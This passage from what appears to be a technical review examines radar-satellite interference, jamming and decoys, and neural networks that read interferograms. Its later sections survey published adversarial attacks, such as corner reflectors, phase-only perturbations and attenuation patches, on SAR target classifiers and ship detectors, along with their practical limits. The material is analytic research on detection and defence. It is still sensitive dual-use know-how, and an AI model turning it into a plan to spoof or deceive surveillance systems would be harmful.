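A place without stripes may still have a radar. Sentinel-1 passes over only every few days, and it records a radar only if the radar is transmitting at that moment. The radar must also work close to the satellite's own frequency, as Naval News' *Hidden Threat To Navies* (2020) notes. ESA's filter also removes much of the interference that the tracker relies on. If stripes at a site became fainter after March 2022, the filter could be the reason and the radar might still be there.

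### Early results from NISAR

NISAR uses a wavelength of about 24 cm, in the same band as LuTan-1. *NISAR L-band Product Status* (Fattahi, Ghaemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a coherence map of the United States and India made from uncalibrated images. It attributes dark spots of low coherence to interference along the southern US border, around Texas, Nevada and Oklahoma, and at the borders of India. Coherence in Texas was otherwise about 0.85.

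According to the Alaska Satellite Facility's guide for users of the early data, *Pre-Calibration Product Known Issues* (2026), interference typically appears as bright blobs or sharp bands in the images and as low coherence in the interferograms. As with Sentinel-1, the damage is clearest where the ground reflects little.

Interference can also enter through the correction for the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. This layer strongly changes the phase at NISAR's wavelength. NISAR transmits in a main band and a narrow second band. The ionosphere affects the two bands differently, so software can compare their phases to estimate its effect and subtract it.

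This calculation magnifies errors because the bands are close together. If f is the radar's frequency and Δf the separation between the bands, a phase error in one band is multiplied by about f/(2Δf) in the estimate. For a separation of 50 MHz, the factor is about 13. Software then smooths the estimate, which reduces the error but can spread it to neighbouring pixels. Interference in the narrow band could therefore damage an interferogram whose main band is clean. The Alaska Satellite Facility reports that interference can leave local errors in the ionospheric correction, but it does not measure how they affect estimates of ground movement.

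Leaving out the correction is hardly a way to avoid such errors, because the uncorrected phase variation can be large. Fattahi and colleagues report that the variation across a NISAR scene corresponds on average to about 225 cm before corrections for the ionosphere, the lower atmosphere and solid Earth tides, and about 8 cm afterwards. In one example, the ionosphere caused more than 95% of the observed phase.

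Fattahi and colleagues have also put an interference filter into routine use. They show example interferograms and coherence maps from Austin and San Francisco before and after filtering, but give no success rate. Outside researchers can now measure one because calibrated NISAR data became public on 20 July 2026, starting with observations from 17 June, according to NASA's *NISAR L-Band Data Released, Expanding Record of Surface Changes* (2026).

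### Jamming and decoys in 2026

NISAR has already recorded interference from one deliberate jammer. In GPS World's *Converging on the jammer*, Sean Gorman describes a device in southern Iran that jammed satellite navigation on 8 and 20 January 2026 but was inactive on two dates in December. Independent signals intelligence had established its position. The jammer's noise leaked into NISAR's band, which is only 30 MHz from one of the GPS frequencies, and left streaks in the images from both January dates. Gorman used the streaks to estimate the jammer's position to within about 6 km.

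The jamming was deliberate, but the radar was not its target. People arguing about Rostov and Sevastopol tend to treat intent to jam and intent to disturb the satellite as one question, but proof that a transmitter was a jammer would not show that anyone meant to disturb the satellite.

The case could also provide a useful test for interferometry. Gorman used NISAR images from three successive passes, on 27 December, 8 January and 20 January, but did not make interferograms from them. The images could form one pair with interference in only one image and another with interference in both. Because the jammer emits broadband noise, its signal should not correlate between dates, so it would probably lower coherence, as in Dubai.

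Deliberate deception of radar satellites is also under way in Ukraine. *Le renseignement militaire ukrainien sollicite Iceye face aux nouveaux leurres radar russes* (Intelligence Online, September 2026) reported that Ukrainian military intelligence was finding more false targets in radar images of important Russian sites. The agency attributed them to a new generation of Russian decoys and asked ICEYE for advice on adapting its imaging. The Russian manufacturer Rusbal makes inflatable decoys with a treated skin that gives a believable radar echo.

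These decoys imitate how military equipment looks in an ordinary radar image, but they do not produce the controlled phase needed to fake ground movement. An inflatable that sways in the wind would probably just lower the coherence. The Ukrainian case shows that a state will invest in deceiving radar satellites, but it is not an example of InSAR spoofing.

### Denial without a documented spoof

A short search found no documented case of anyone successfully spoofing a working satellite's InSAR data. In the cases described here, transmitters hid part of an image or lowered coherence, and the decoys deceived people looking at image brightness.

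Denial, by contrast, is routine and needs no special equipment. A weather radar or a coastal surveillance radar can leave a gap in a record of ground movement without its operator knowing. Anyone who wants to hide movement on purpose therefore has cover, because their transmitter could pass for an ordinary radar. At Sevastopol, analysts who agreed on what the images showed disagreed about whether the interference was deliberate.

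The lack of a documented spoof is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Analysts found the known cases of interference because stripes and blank areas are conspicuous, but a successful spoof would look like ordinary ground. ESA's filter would probably not reveal one either. When Hajduch and colleagues tested it on the German scene, they judged the result by the echo of a calibration transponder, which the filter restored almost unchanged. Calibration depends on preserving that echo, but this also means the filter can remove interference and leave a transponder's signal in place.

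## Neural networks that read interferograms

Sentinel-1 produces far more interferograms than people can inspect, so researchers train neural networks to do part of the work. Some networks flag interferograms in which a volcano seems to be deforming. Others unwrap the phase or filter out noise, which changes the data that later steps use. Networks can also search finished maps of ground movement. *Deep Learning Framework for Detecting Ground Deformation in the Built Environment* (Anantrasirichai, Biggs and colleagues, 2020) adapts one to search the UK for movement linked to coal mining, groundwater withdrawal, landslides and tunnelling.

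Nobody appears to have tested these networks with a deliberately false signal. The closest evidence is the track record of volcano detectors, which often give wrong results because of weather.

### A detector for deforming volcanoes

A convolutional neural network learns small filters that it slides across an image, first to pick out edges and then to recognise shapes made of edges. In *Detecting Volcano Deformation in InSAR using Deep learning* (2018), Anantrasirichai, Albino and colleagues applied several such networks to volcanic regions in Ethiopia, Kenya, Italy and Turkey. AlexNet, pretrained on everyday photographs, performed best and correctly classified 89.9% of the samples with deformation and 99.2% of those without. In their design, an expert checks each detection and adds the false alarms to the training data.

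The main obstacle to training these networks is that deformation is rare. Among 30,249 Sentinel-1 interferograms of about 900 volcanoes from 2016 and 2017, experts found it in only 42, all from four volcanoes. A network trained on those alone might learn features peculiar to the four volcanoes. Anantrasirichai, Biggs and colleagues (2019) therefore simulated the training examples in *A deep learning approach to detecting volcano deformation from satellite imagery*. They calculated how the ground would move above magma chambers, sheets of rising magma and earthquakes, then added two kinds of atmospheric delay. Half of the examples contained both deformation and atmospheric delays, and the rest contained only the delays.

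The detector works on wrapped phase, which avoids unwrapping errors:

1. Software converts the phase to shades of grey and cuts the interferogram into overlapping squares, each 224 pixels wide.
2. It looks for the sharp edges where the phase jumps from the end of one cycle to the start of the next. Squares without such an edge count as background and never reach the network.
3. The network gives each remaining square a probability of deformation.
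4. Software merges the probabilities into a map and flags the interferogram if the highest value exceeds 0.5.
5. An expert reviews the flagged interferograms.

The 2019 study compared several versions on the same 30,249 interferograms.

| Training data | Deformation found | False alarms | Deformation missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images from Envisat, an older satellite | 42 | 1,327 | 0 |
| The same, retrained with Sentinel-1 examples | 42 | 62 | 0 |
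| Synthetic examples only | 41 | 321 | 1 |
| Synthetic and real examples | 41 | 11 | 1 |
| Synthetic examples in graded mixtures, and real examples | 41 | 9 | 1 |

The version trained only on synthetic examples raised a false alarm for about 1% of the interferograms without deformation. Because deformation is rare, this meant nearly eight false alarms for every correct one.

The results with 9 and 11 false alarms are probably too favourable, because the team took real examples for retraining from the same interferograms it used for testing. It shifted the squares so that no training square was identical to a test square, but a shifted square still shows many of the same fringes.

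Success on synthetic data can also mislead. One version learned deformation and the two kinds of atmospheric signal as three separate patterns. It classified almost every synthetic test image correctly but detected none of the real deformation, because real interferograms contain all three patterns at once. A defence that works on simulated spoofing could fail on real spoofing for the same reason.

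### Weather as a test of misleading phase

Water vapour slows the radar wave slightly, so a more humid day adds phase as if the ground were farther away. The wave crosses less air above the summit of a tall volcano than above its foot. A change in humidity between two dates can therefore produce fringes that follow the contours of the mountain, much like those from a magma chamber swelling or emptying. Turbulent air adds irregular patterns about 10 km across.

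Most of the false alarms in the 2019 study came from layered air of this kind. The team subtracted the delay that a weather model predicted from the 12 false alarms produced by its two best versions. Neither version then flagged any of the 12, and both still flagged the real deformation. However, three of the corrected interferograms scored between 0.45 and 0.48, just below the threshold. A third version still flagged Mount Pico in the Azores, which is on an island too small for a weather model with a resolution of about 10 km to capture.

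*Large-scale demonstration of machine learning for the detection of volcanic deformation* (Biggs, Anantrasirichai and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test with less reassuring results. The detector flagged 3,323 of 592,224 interferograms, which covered 1,084 volcanoes. Of the 16 volcanoes it flagged most persistently, five had erupted, six were deforming slowly and two showed non-volcanic movement. The atmosphere caused the flags at the other three. Mount Fuji had 165 flags, the second-highest total, and weather correction still left 64. Biggs and colleagues attribute the remaining signal to the steep terrain, seasonal snow and poor coherence.

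These false alarms show that a coherent pattern of fringes can trigger an alert when the ground has not moved. A deliberate signal with the same pattern would probably trigger one too. But weather correction would not remove that signal, because the correction subtracts only the delay that the weather model predicts. An analyst might even trust the alert more because it remained after the correction.

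Repeated flags are also weaker confirmation than they seem. The processing system links each radar image to at least the next three, so a sudden, lasting movement appears in at least six interferograms. Unusual weather on a single date also affects six, three that end on that date and three that begin on it, and a false ground signal on one date would do the same. Biggs and colleagues require at least two flags to treat a volcano as a possible detection, and either disturbance could pass that test. The direction of apparent movement would distinguish a one-day disturbance from lasting movement, because the disturbance reverses sign between the first three interferograms and the last three. This check would fail if the false phase stayed in place on later dates, because it would then look like lasting movement.

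Weather is also an incomplete substitute for an attacker because it is not designed to exploit a network's weaknesses, so a low rate of alarms caused by weather does not show how the network would respond to a signal designed to mislead it. Weather also naturally covers large areas, whereas an attacker would have to create a signal that wide. In these interferograms, a pixel is about 110 metres across and averages roughly 120 of the satellite's full-resolution pixels. The strongest reflector in the Ostrava experiment raised the echo of its own full-resolution pixel about 25-fold. If the surrounding ground is equally bright and coherent, such a reflector would contribute only about a fifth as much as the ground to the averaged pixel. A single such device is therefore unlikely to imitate an inflating volcano, which produces fringes several kilometres wide.

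### Movement that the detector misses

Hiding movement from the detector may be easier. Nevados de Chillán in Chile began rising by 10 to 12 cm a year in July 2019, but the detector flagged only one of about 1,400 interferograms. It flagged 61 at Laguna del Maule, also in Chile, where the ground was rising by 20 cm a year. Biggs and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to coherence, which averaged 0.13 to 0.20 at Chillán and was higher at Laguna del Maule. The detector also missed the sinking and rising that other researchers traced over six years at Masaya, a Nicaraguan volcano where coherence averaged only 0.08 to 0.11.

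Interference that lowers coherence could keep the detector from flagging anything in the same way. Expert review would offer little protection, since the experts look only at interferograms that the network has flagged. An operator would need a separate warning where coherence has fallen too low for the detector to work.

Slow movement is hard to detect even with good data. For volcanoes where the detector did find deformation, Biggs and colleagues estimate that the ground had to move 5.9 cm before detection became likely, with a range from 2.1 cm at Tambora in Indonesia to 9.9 cm at Domuyo in Argentina. To find slower movement, they add up the displacement over many dates and wrap it again at intervals of 2.8, 1.4, 0.7 and 0.35 cm. At the shortest interval, 3.5 mm of movement produces a full fringe. False movement would do the same, and short intervals already cause many false alarms.

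Adding up displacement can also hide a reversal in the ground's movement. At Svartsengi in Iceland, the ground had been sinking for years when it began to rise in early 2020. The rise partly cancelled the earlier sinking, so the probability of deformation briefly fell just as volcanic unrest began. A false signal opposite to the real movement could lower the probability in the same way.

### Transformers and current scores

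*Learning from Synthetic InSAR with Vision Transformers* (Bountos, Michail and Papoutsis, 2022) replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how much each patch should influence the interpretation of the others. The network trained only on synthetic interferograms at first. It learned a prototype for each class, a typical point in a simplified mathematical space, and assigned each new interferogram to the class with the nearer prototype. It then labeled real interferograms and trained further on those labels.

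The final version reached an accuracy of 97.1%, compared with 91% for the previous best method. But accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms when deformation is rare. On the 30,249 interferograms of the 2019 study, software that never raised an alert would be 99.86% accurate. Training on automatic labels could also reinforce an error if the network mislabels a false signal in the archive, a risk that Bountos and colleagues did not test.

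Papadopoulos, Bountos and colleagues (2026) offer a more informative benchmark in *Thalia*. Their dataset has 19,942 samples from 44 of the world's most active volcanoes, with expert labels, coherence, terrain height, and measures of humidity, pressure and temperature. They trained networks on data up to May 2019 and tested them on data from 2020 and 2021. They report precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases the network finds. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

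The best network for single interferograms had a precision of 94%, a recall of 69% and an F1 score of 79%. That means it found about 350 of the 509 test interferograms with deformation and raised about 24 false alarms among the 5,992 without it. The best network for outlining the deforming area used three interferograms at a time and had an F1 score of 75%.

Adding weather data improved most of the networks that gave a yes-or-no answer, but made little difference to the best of those that read single interferograms. It made every network worse at outlining deformation. Papadopoulos and colleagues suspect that the networks lost detail because they combined the coarse weather data with the detailed radar data too early.

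They also tested the networks on three regions left out of training: the Galápagos, the East African Rift and the South Aegean. The F1 score of the best single-interferogram network fell from 79% to 72%, which they describe as strong generalisation. But this test set contained far more deformation than the main one, which makes a high F1 score easier to achieve. Precision was 60% and recall 91%, which implies about 525 false alarms among 1,381 interferograms without deformation, a rate of 38% compared with 0.4% in the main test. Some of these alarms may be due to labelling errors, since the experts' labels are uncertain. Even so, ordinary data cause too many false alarms for an operator to treat an unexpected alert from a new region as a sign of spoofing.

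### Learned phase unwrapping

A phase-unwrapping network takes the wrapped phase and predicts the full displacement. In *When Less Is More*, Singh and Singh (2026) compared four versions of the U-Net, a convolutional network that first shrinks an image to find its broad structure and then restores the detail. They used 39,724 small patches from 20 regions, reserved three whole regions for testing, and found that the simplest network performed best.

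| Network | Parameters | Share of variation explained (R²) | Typical error | Predictions within 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain U-Net | 7.76 million | 0.834 | 1.01 cm | 88.0% |
| With weighted channels | 8.29 million | 0.786 | 1.15 cm | 80.7% |
| With attention | 11.37 million | 0.622 | 1.53 cm | 75.6% |
| Hybrid of several methods | 17.21 million | 0.588 | 1.60 cm | 67.5% |

The two largest networks added fine patterns that were not in the reference data. These patterns repeated about every three pixels or less (more than 0.3 cycles per pixel). Singh and Singh call them unphysical because the Earth's crust usually bends smoothly. They suggest that attention, which relates distant parts of an image, is better suited to objects with sharp outlines than to gradual ground movement.

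The comparison does not settle whether simple networks are better in general. The networks were scored against the output of SNAPHU, a standard unwrapping program, so a network that corrected one of SNAPHU's mistakes would be scored as wrong there. Singh and Singh kept only patches with a mean coherence above 0.5, which excludes the places where unwrapping is hardest. They acknowledge that the networks differed in size and that they split the data in only one way.

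Real movement can also be abrupt. *An InSAR Phase Unwrapping Framework for Large-scale and Complex Events* (2026) presents a network for earthquakes that break the surface, where the displacement jumps across the fault. In *InSAR Phase Unwrapping via Integrated Multi-Model Deep Learning*, Wu and Niu (2026) report that a U-Net with attention recovered terrain from TanDEM-X data much better than a classical algorithm. This does not contradict the result of Singh and Singh, because Wu and Niu did not compare their network with a plain U-Net.

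Both kinds of error could affect the detection of spoofing. Artefacts from a complex network could trigger software that checks for unnatural patterns. A network biased towards smooth results could blur the step at the edge of a false area, which might otherwise have revealed it. No published study has tested either effect.

An operator could in principle check a network's prediction by wrapping it again and comparing it with the input interferogram. An unwrapped phase should differ from the wrapped phase only by whole cycles, but the output of a network that predicts displacement directly may not. The plain U-Net's typical error of 1 cm is more than a third of a Sentinel-1 cycle. The comparison would reveal errors that the network added, but not a false phase that was already in the interferogram.

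### Learned noise filters

Unlike brightness in a photograph, phase in an interferogram wraps around at 360 degrees. Phases of 1 and 359 degrees are therefore only 2 degrees apart, but ordinary subtraction gives 358. *InSARFlow* reports that a U-Net trained to filter noise using ordinary subtraction left a gap in its output near zero. Training with a circular measure of error removed the gap and reduced the mean squared error on synthetic data from 0.154 to 0.034. The InSARFlow model, which treats phase as a position on a circle at every step, reached 0.026. This corresponds to a typical error of about 9 degrees, or 0.7 mm for Sentinel-1.

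On real data from Mexico City, the network's output typically differed from the reference by about 40 degrees, or 3.1 mm. The reference came from another algorithm that used all 40 images in the series, so the figure measures agreement with that algorithm, not with the true movement. The team noticed no invented fringes, but the network lost some complex ones when the two images were 468 days apart.

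### Attacks on phase

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a learned system err. Short searches found no published adversarial tests on interferograms, unwrapping networks or displacement series, but did not separately cover tests on coherence maps. Published attacks on radar networks, such as *SAIPAS* (2025), mostly target object recognition in ordinary radar images.

The nearest work is by Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Perturbing the Phase*, who attacked networks that classify radar images and medical scans containing both amplitude and phase. One attack could change only the phase. If X is a pixel's complex value and ε the largest allowed change to it, the phase can shift by at most

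2 arcsin(ε / 2|X|)

When |X| is no more than ε/2, the phase can take any value. Weak pixels are therefore the easiest to alter, as they are for an attacker using a transmitter on the ground.

Attacks that altered only phase, refining the change over several steps, reduced the score on the radar images to zero once ε reached 0.01. Attacks that could alter both amplitude and phase did not do so at any strength tested. This is surprising because the less restricted attacks could have made the same changes. Eilers and colleagues suggest that restricting the attack to phase made a damaging change easier to find. A network that withstands attacks on both amplitude and phase may therefore be vulnerable to one that alters only phase.

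The experiment changed digital files and used the network's internal calculations to choose each change. It involved no interferograms or transmitter. It gives a reason to suspect that networks reading interferograms are fragile, but it doesn't estimate how much false phase would mislead them.

### Why image attacks do not carry over unchanged

Attacks on photographs usually limit how far each pixel's brightness may change, but in an image of wrapped phase, the size of a brightness change doesn't always match the size of the phase change. When the volcano detector converts phase to 256 shades of grey, a change of eight shades is usually about 11 degrees, or 0.9 mm of movement. At the boundary between two cycles, however, a change of 2 degrees can turn a white pixel black, so a limit based on shades of grey would forbid this tiny physical change. The networks of Singh and Singh avoid the jump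 by taking the sine and cosine of the phase as inputs.

Interferograms from the same series also depend on one another. For three dates, the phase differences should satisfy

φ₁₂ + φ₂₃ + φ₃₁ = 0

apart from whole cycles and small effects of averaging. An attacker who edits one interferogram in a file breaks this relation, and so can a noise filter that treats each interferogram separately. A false signal on the ground behaves differently. If it adds a phase error ε to each image, the three errors are ε₁ − ε₂, ε₂ − ε₃ and ε₃ − ε₁, and their sum is zero. The relation can therefore expose some digital tampering, but it would miss a ground signal that dominates its pixels. It also limits the attacker, who cannot choose a separate false pattern for each interferogram.

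The need for smoothness also constrains an attacker. Image attacks often use fine noise that varies from pixel to pixel. A transmitter would have to create that noise through the radar's focusing, and averaging over about 120 full-resolution pixels would remove much of it. A broad, smooth pattern would survive averaging better and look more like real movement, but it would require control over a large area.

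These constraints make some image attacks impractical, but the networks may still be vulnerable. An attacker may also be able to study a network in advance, since the trained models from Bountos and colleagues and from InSARFlow are public. A realistic test would add the false signal to the individual radar images, form all the interferograms from them, and then run the network.

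## Attacks on neural networks that classify radar images

Attacks on networks that recognise vehicles or ships in radar images often succeed, but only in computer experiments. According to the October 2026 revision of *SAIPAS*, nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system, although researchers commonly call their methods "physical".

### What makes an input adversarial

A classifier f takes an image x and returns a label, such as a type of tank. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. An attacker does the reverse, leaving the network alone and changing the image to raise the loss. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, write the usual objective as

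maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel

where δ is the change to the image and ε is the most that any pixel may change. Without the limit the problem would be trivial, since anyone can fool a classifier by swapping one picture for another.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the network and can calculate which changes to an image raise the network's loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker designs the change on a substitute network and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the real one.

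Most of the experiments use MSTAR, a set of radar images that two American defence agencies produced in the 1990s. An airborne radar recorded ten types of military vehicle from all sides, with pixels about 30 cm wide. Classifying these images is easier than real surveillance because each one shows a single vehicle near the centre, and networks commonly label more than 96% of the test images correctly. All the images of one vehicle type also show the same patch of ground, so a network can learn to recognise the surroundings instead of the vehicle.

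### From pixels to objects on the ground

Somebody who edits a file can set every pixel separately. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) calls this hardly feasible in practice, because the attacker would have to break into the radar system. The alternative is to put objects on the ground and let the radar record them. If O stands for the whole imaging process, S for the scene, A for the added objects and v for the viewing direction, the objective in *SAIPAS* becomes

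maximise the average over v of L(f(O(S, v) + O(A, v)), y)

The attacker chooses only the objects' positions and orientations. For four corner reflectors, that is 13 numbers, compared with 7,744 pixel values in an 88-by-88-pixel image.

The imaging process also restricts the attacker. When the radar focuses the image, a bright point spreads into neighbouring pixels, so the attacker cannot alter one pixel without altering its neighbours. Speckle, the grain caused by the many small reflections within each pixel, also hides small changes. On rough ground, the amplitude has a standard deviation of about 52% of its mean, so a carefully chosen change of one or two shades of grey is of little use unless the attacker can predict the speckle in a future image. The objects must also work wherever the radar is, and against a network that the attacker may never have seen.

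*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) tests how well attacks still work after ordinary image processing. It compares attacks that change pixels with attacks that use simulated scatterers, which are simple shapes such as corners and edges that return a strong echo. The table gives the average share of images that eight networks misclassified after each kind of processing.

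| Attack | No processing | Added noise | Median filter | Resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated scatterer | 53.7% | 53.7% | 40.1% | 53.7% |
| Tiny changes to every pixel (PGD) | 42.4% | 30.2% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Smallest change that fools the network (DeepFool) | 96.1% | 30.5% | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Altered speckle | 80.0% | 79.5% | 69.2% | 76.7% |

DeepFool was the most effective attack in the table before the images were filtered and one of the weakest afterwards. The scatterer kept most of its effect because its echo is strong and covers several pixels. The attack that rewrites the speckle in an image file kept even more of its effect, although nobody has a way to arrange speckle on the ground. A physical attack needs to survive filtering, but an attack that does so isn't necessarily physically possible.

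### Attacks built from scatterers

Peng and colleagues cite an earlier scatterer attack, published by Dang and colleagues in 2021, that succeeded 42% of the time against a simpler classifier with only two classes. Peng and colleagues tested their own attack on 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight networks had classified correctly, and gave the attacker a copy of each network. One scatterer fooled the networks in 53.7% of cases, two in 77.1% and three in 87.2%.

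The attacks did much worse against networks other than the one they were designed on, fooling them only 25.7% of the time on average with three scatterers. The success rate also fell if the scatterer was weaker or stronger than planned. Shifting the scatterer towards or away from the radar affected the success rate more than shifting it along the flight direction.

Peng and colleagues let the scatterers start in the vehicle's radar shadow as well as on the vehicle. The shadow's clear outline helps a network recognise the vehicle, so a bright spot there could disrupt recognition. But the shadow is dark because little of the radar's pulse reaches it, and a real reflector there would have little to reflect.

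In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023), Ye, Kannan and colleagues therefore required every scatterer to be on the vehicle. They attacked nine networks with one to three scatterers on 100 MSTAR images, again with full knowledge of each network. Their bar charts show a much higher success rate than the earlier method achieved after they deleted any of its scatterers that fell outside the vehicle. This comparison shows that the earlier method often relied on places where a reflector would not work, but not that positions on the vehicle are inherently more effective.

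Both studies used real radar images of vehicles but simulated the scatterers, and neither tested a physical reflector.

### Unknown viewing angles

In these attacks, the attacker is assumed to know where the radar will be and designs the scatterers for that view. In *SAIPAS*, the attacker knows the network and the radar's technical specifications, but not the direction from which the radar will look. Software searches for one arrangement of corner reflectors that misleads the network from as many directions as possible.

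| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the direction | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four, arranged at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight | Nothing | 82.2% |
| One | To within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One | Exactly | 99.2% |

The random arrangement, the most useful baseline, had the same number of reflectors as the 69.1% attack and covered every horizontal direction, yet it seldom fooled the network. Most of the effect therefore came from arranging the bright spots to exploit the network. The 99.2% is best read as an upper limit, because the team tested each arrangement only on the image it was designed for.

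The test of viewing angles used MSTAR, which has images from all around each vehicle but from few heights. For seven of the ten vehicle types, it has images from only two angles, 73 and 75 degrees from the vertical. The other three types also have images from 45 and 60 degrees. Sentinel-1 looks down at 20 to 45 degrees from the vertical, so the results provide almost no evidence about its viewing angles.

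The arrangements transferred unevenly between networks. Those designed on AConvNet, a small network made for radar images, fooled the general-purpose network AlexNet in 76.9% of cases, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Arrangements designed on other networks were less effective when tested on a different network, and MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest to fool.

The simulation has a firmer physical basis than earlier ones. Its formula for a reflector's echo builds on one that agreed closely with measurements in earlier work, and the simulated echo goes through the same processing steps as a real one. But MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale, so the team had to assume how bright a reflector would look beside a vehicle. The simulation also leaves out echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and it ignores that the vehicle may hide a reflector from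 the radar. The team acknowledges that this last omission may exaggerate how many directions the attack covers.

### Do effective attacks have to be visible?

In the SRAW paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that a change to a radar image large enough to fool the network tends to be noticeable. A radar image of a vehicle is mostly featureless ground with a few bright points, so it lacks the colour and texture that can hide a change in a photograph.

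SRAW is meant to reduce the problem by bending the image instead of adding brightness. It shifts the background more than the vehicle, because the networks rely heavily on the background. When the attacker had full knowledge of the target network, SRAW succeeded in 78.62% of cases on average across eight networks, compared with 74.11% for the best of eight earlier methods.

The team measured how visible the changes were with a standard similarity score, which equals 1 for identical images. SRAW's images scored 0.57, and the other methods' images scored between 0.44 and 0.56. Even the least conspicuous attack therefore changed the image considerably, which supports the argument. However, the team did not ask radar analysts whether they could spot the changes.

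In tests by Peng and colleagues, changes of less than one shade in 256 fooled MobileNetV2 every time but AConvNet only 2.3% of the time. An effective attack can therefore be invisible if the network is fragile enough. But those tiny changes mostly failed after filtering, so the dilemma is more convincing for attacks that have to survive processing than for attacks in general.

SRAW has also been tested only digitally. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical version as challenging and suggest deceptive jamming as a possible method. Reflectors could not carry out the attack, because warping the image requires moving the ground's own echoes to new positions.

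A few months later, three members of the team proposed a method closer to jamming. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes how to darken ships slightly in a pattern that confuses a ship detector. On 100 images, with full knowledge of the detector, the researchers cut its detection score from 97.9 to 37.2. The share of ships it missed rose from 4% to 41%, and false alarms rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image. The best of three older methods lowered the score only to 64.0. The older methods placed their patches at random, while the new one used the true positions of the ships, so part of its advantage comes from better placement.

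The team edited image files, and darkening pixels with a transmitted signal would be harder. In the arrow model, an added signal darkens a pixel only if it opposes the true echo. A signal with half the echo's amplitude and exactly the opposite phase halves the brightness. If its phase is 60 degrees off, which corresponds to 4.6 mm of range at Sentinel-1's wavelength, the brightness falls by only 13%. At 90 degrees off, the pixel becomes brighter. A transmitter that doesn't know the phase of each pixel's echo will on average add brightness. Darkening a ship in a chosen pattern would therefore require the same phase control as InSAR spoofing, even though the detector doesn't use phase.

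### RAND's case against these attacks

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, questioned whether anyone would use such attacks in a real conflict. They imagined one side trying to hide a valuable asset from an opponent whose software searches photographs, radar images and intercepted communications. They considered only attempts to hide objects, not decoys. They also left out digital tampering, since an attacker inside the opponent's network could do more damage in other ways.

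The radar test used MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger scenes. The team trained a network to find and identify the vehicles, which scored 57 out of 100 at baseline. Placing a simulated corner reflector at the centre of each vehicle lowered the score to 32. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect, which fits the low success of random arrangements in *SAIPAS*. Retraining the network on vehicles with reflectors brought the score back to 56.

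Zhang and colleagues at RAND draw two objections from this. The defender can retrain the network to cancel the effect, and the reflectors make the site conspicuous. Software much simpler than a neural network can find bright spots, and an analyst who sees them may use another sensor to check the site. The first objection is weaker, because the test of the retrained network kept the reflectors in the same central position and so does not show what would happen if the attacker moved them. Retraining also requires the defender to know about the attack already.

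*SAIPAS* takes the opposite view of visibility, arguing that an attacker has less need to be subtle because people find radar images hard to read and are likely to depend on software. Which view applies depends on the kind of monitoring. An analyst who studies one important site will probably notice new bright spots, but a service that processes whole countries automatically may not show the image to anyone.

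Of these experiments, only RAND's photographic test used a physical attack and recorded it with a real sensor. The team printed coloured patches, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Digital versions of the patches had reduced detection almost to zero on three networks. The printed patches prevented the networks from outlining the Jeep correctly at low altitude, but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimates that a patch meant for a distant aircraft would have to be at least as large as a football field. Radar reflectors avoid this problem because a small one can return a very strong echo, but the weaker performance of the printed patches is a reason for caution about attacks tested only digitally.

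In a separate experiment, RAND tested how much an attacker needs to know. An attacker with a copy of a simple photograph classifier reduced its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who didn't know its structure or training data still reduced it to 18%. This weakens RAND's conclusion that attacks are impractical because they require so much knowledge, though the team warns that its test images were unusually uniform. The radar results support the conclusion better, because Peng and colleagues' scatterers lost most of their effect on unfamiliar networks.

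For intercepted speech, crude methods disrupted speaker identification more than a sophisticated adversarial attack did. Software identified the speaker correctly in 82% of recordings on average. The adversarial attack lowered this to 70%, added static lowered it to 56%, and a slightly reduced sampling rate lowered it to 32%. However, RAND noted that adversarial attacks on speech were improving quickly.

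RAND also recommends comparing readings from different kinds of sensor, because a pattern that fools a camera would not fool a radar. But a simple majority vote may fail if several sensors err together. RAND's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after its sensors kept reclassifying her and the software discarded her earlier track each time.

Later simulations in *SAIPAS* show that not knowing the radar's direction lowers the attack's success rate but does not prevent the attack. Other practical obstacles remain, and *SAIPAS* lists several. The attacker needs accurate radar specifications and must place the reflectors precisely, the reflectors may obstruct the vehicle's moving parts, and someone has to realign them if the vehicle shifts.

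The RAND argument that matters most for interferometry is that a transmitter able to add false information anywhere in a radar image could deceive people as well as software. Its owner would therefore have no reason to settle for a pattern that fools only a neural network. The same holds for a transponder that can control phase. If it can make stable ground appear to sink, the analyst, the unwrapping program and the network will all receive the same false movement, and the attacker does not need to know which network the operator uses.

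### What carries over to interferometry

The classifiers in these experiments mostly work with the amplitude of one image. Mandelli, Cannas and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Local Manipulations on SAR Images*, point out that most SAR products contain amplitude alone, while interferometry needs the products that keep the phase. Let s₁ and s₂ be the ground's echoes in one pixel on two dates, and j₁ and j₂ the signals that an attacker adds. A classifier sees only the amplitude

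|s₁ + j₁|

whereas a network that reads interferograms sees the phase of

(s₁ + j₁)(s₂ + j₂)*

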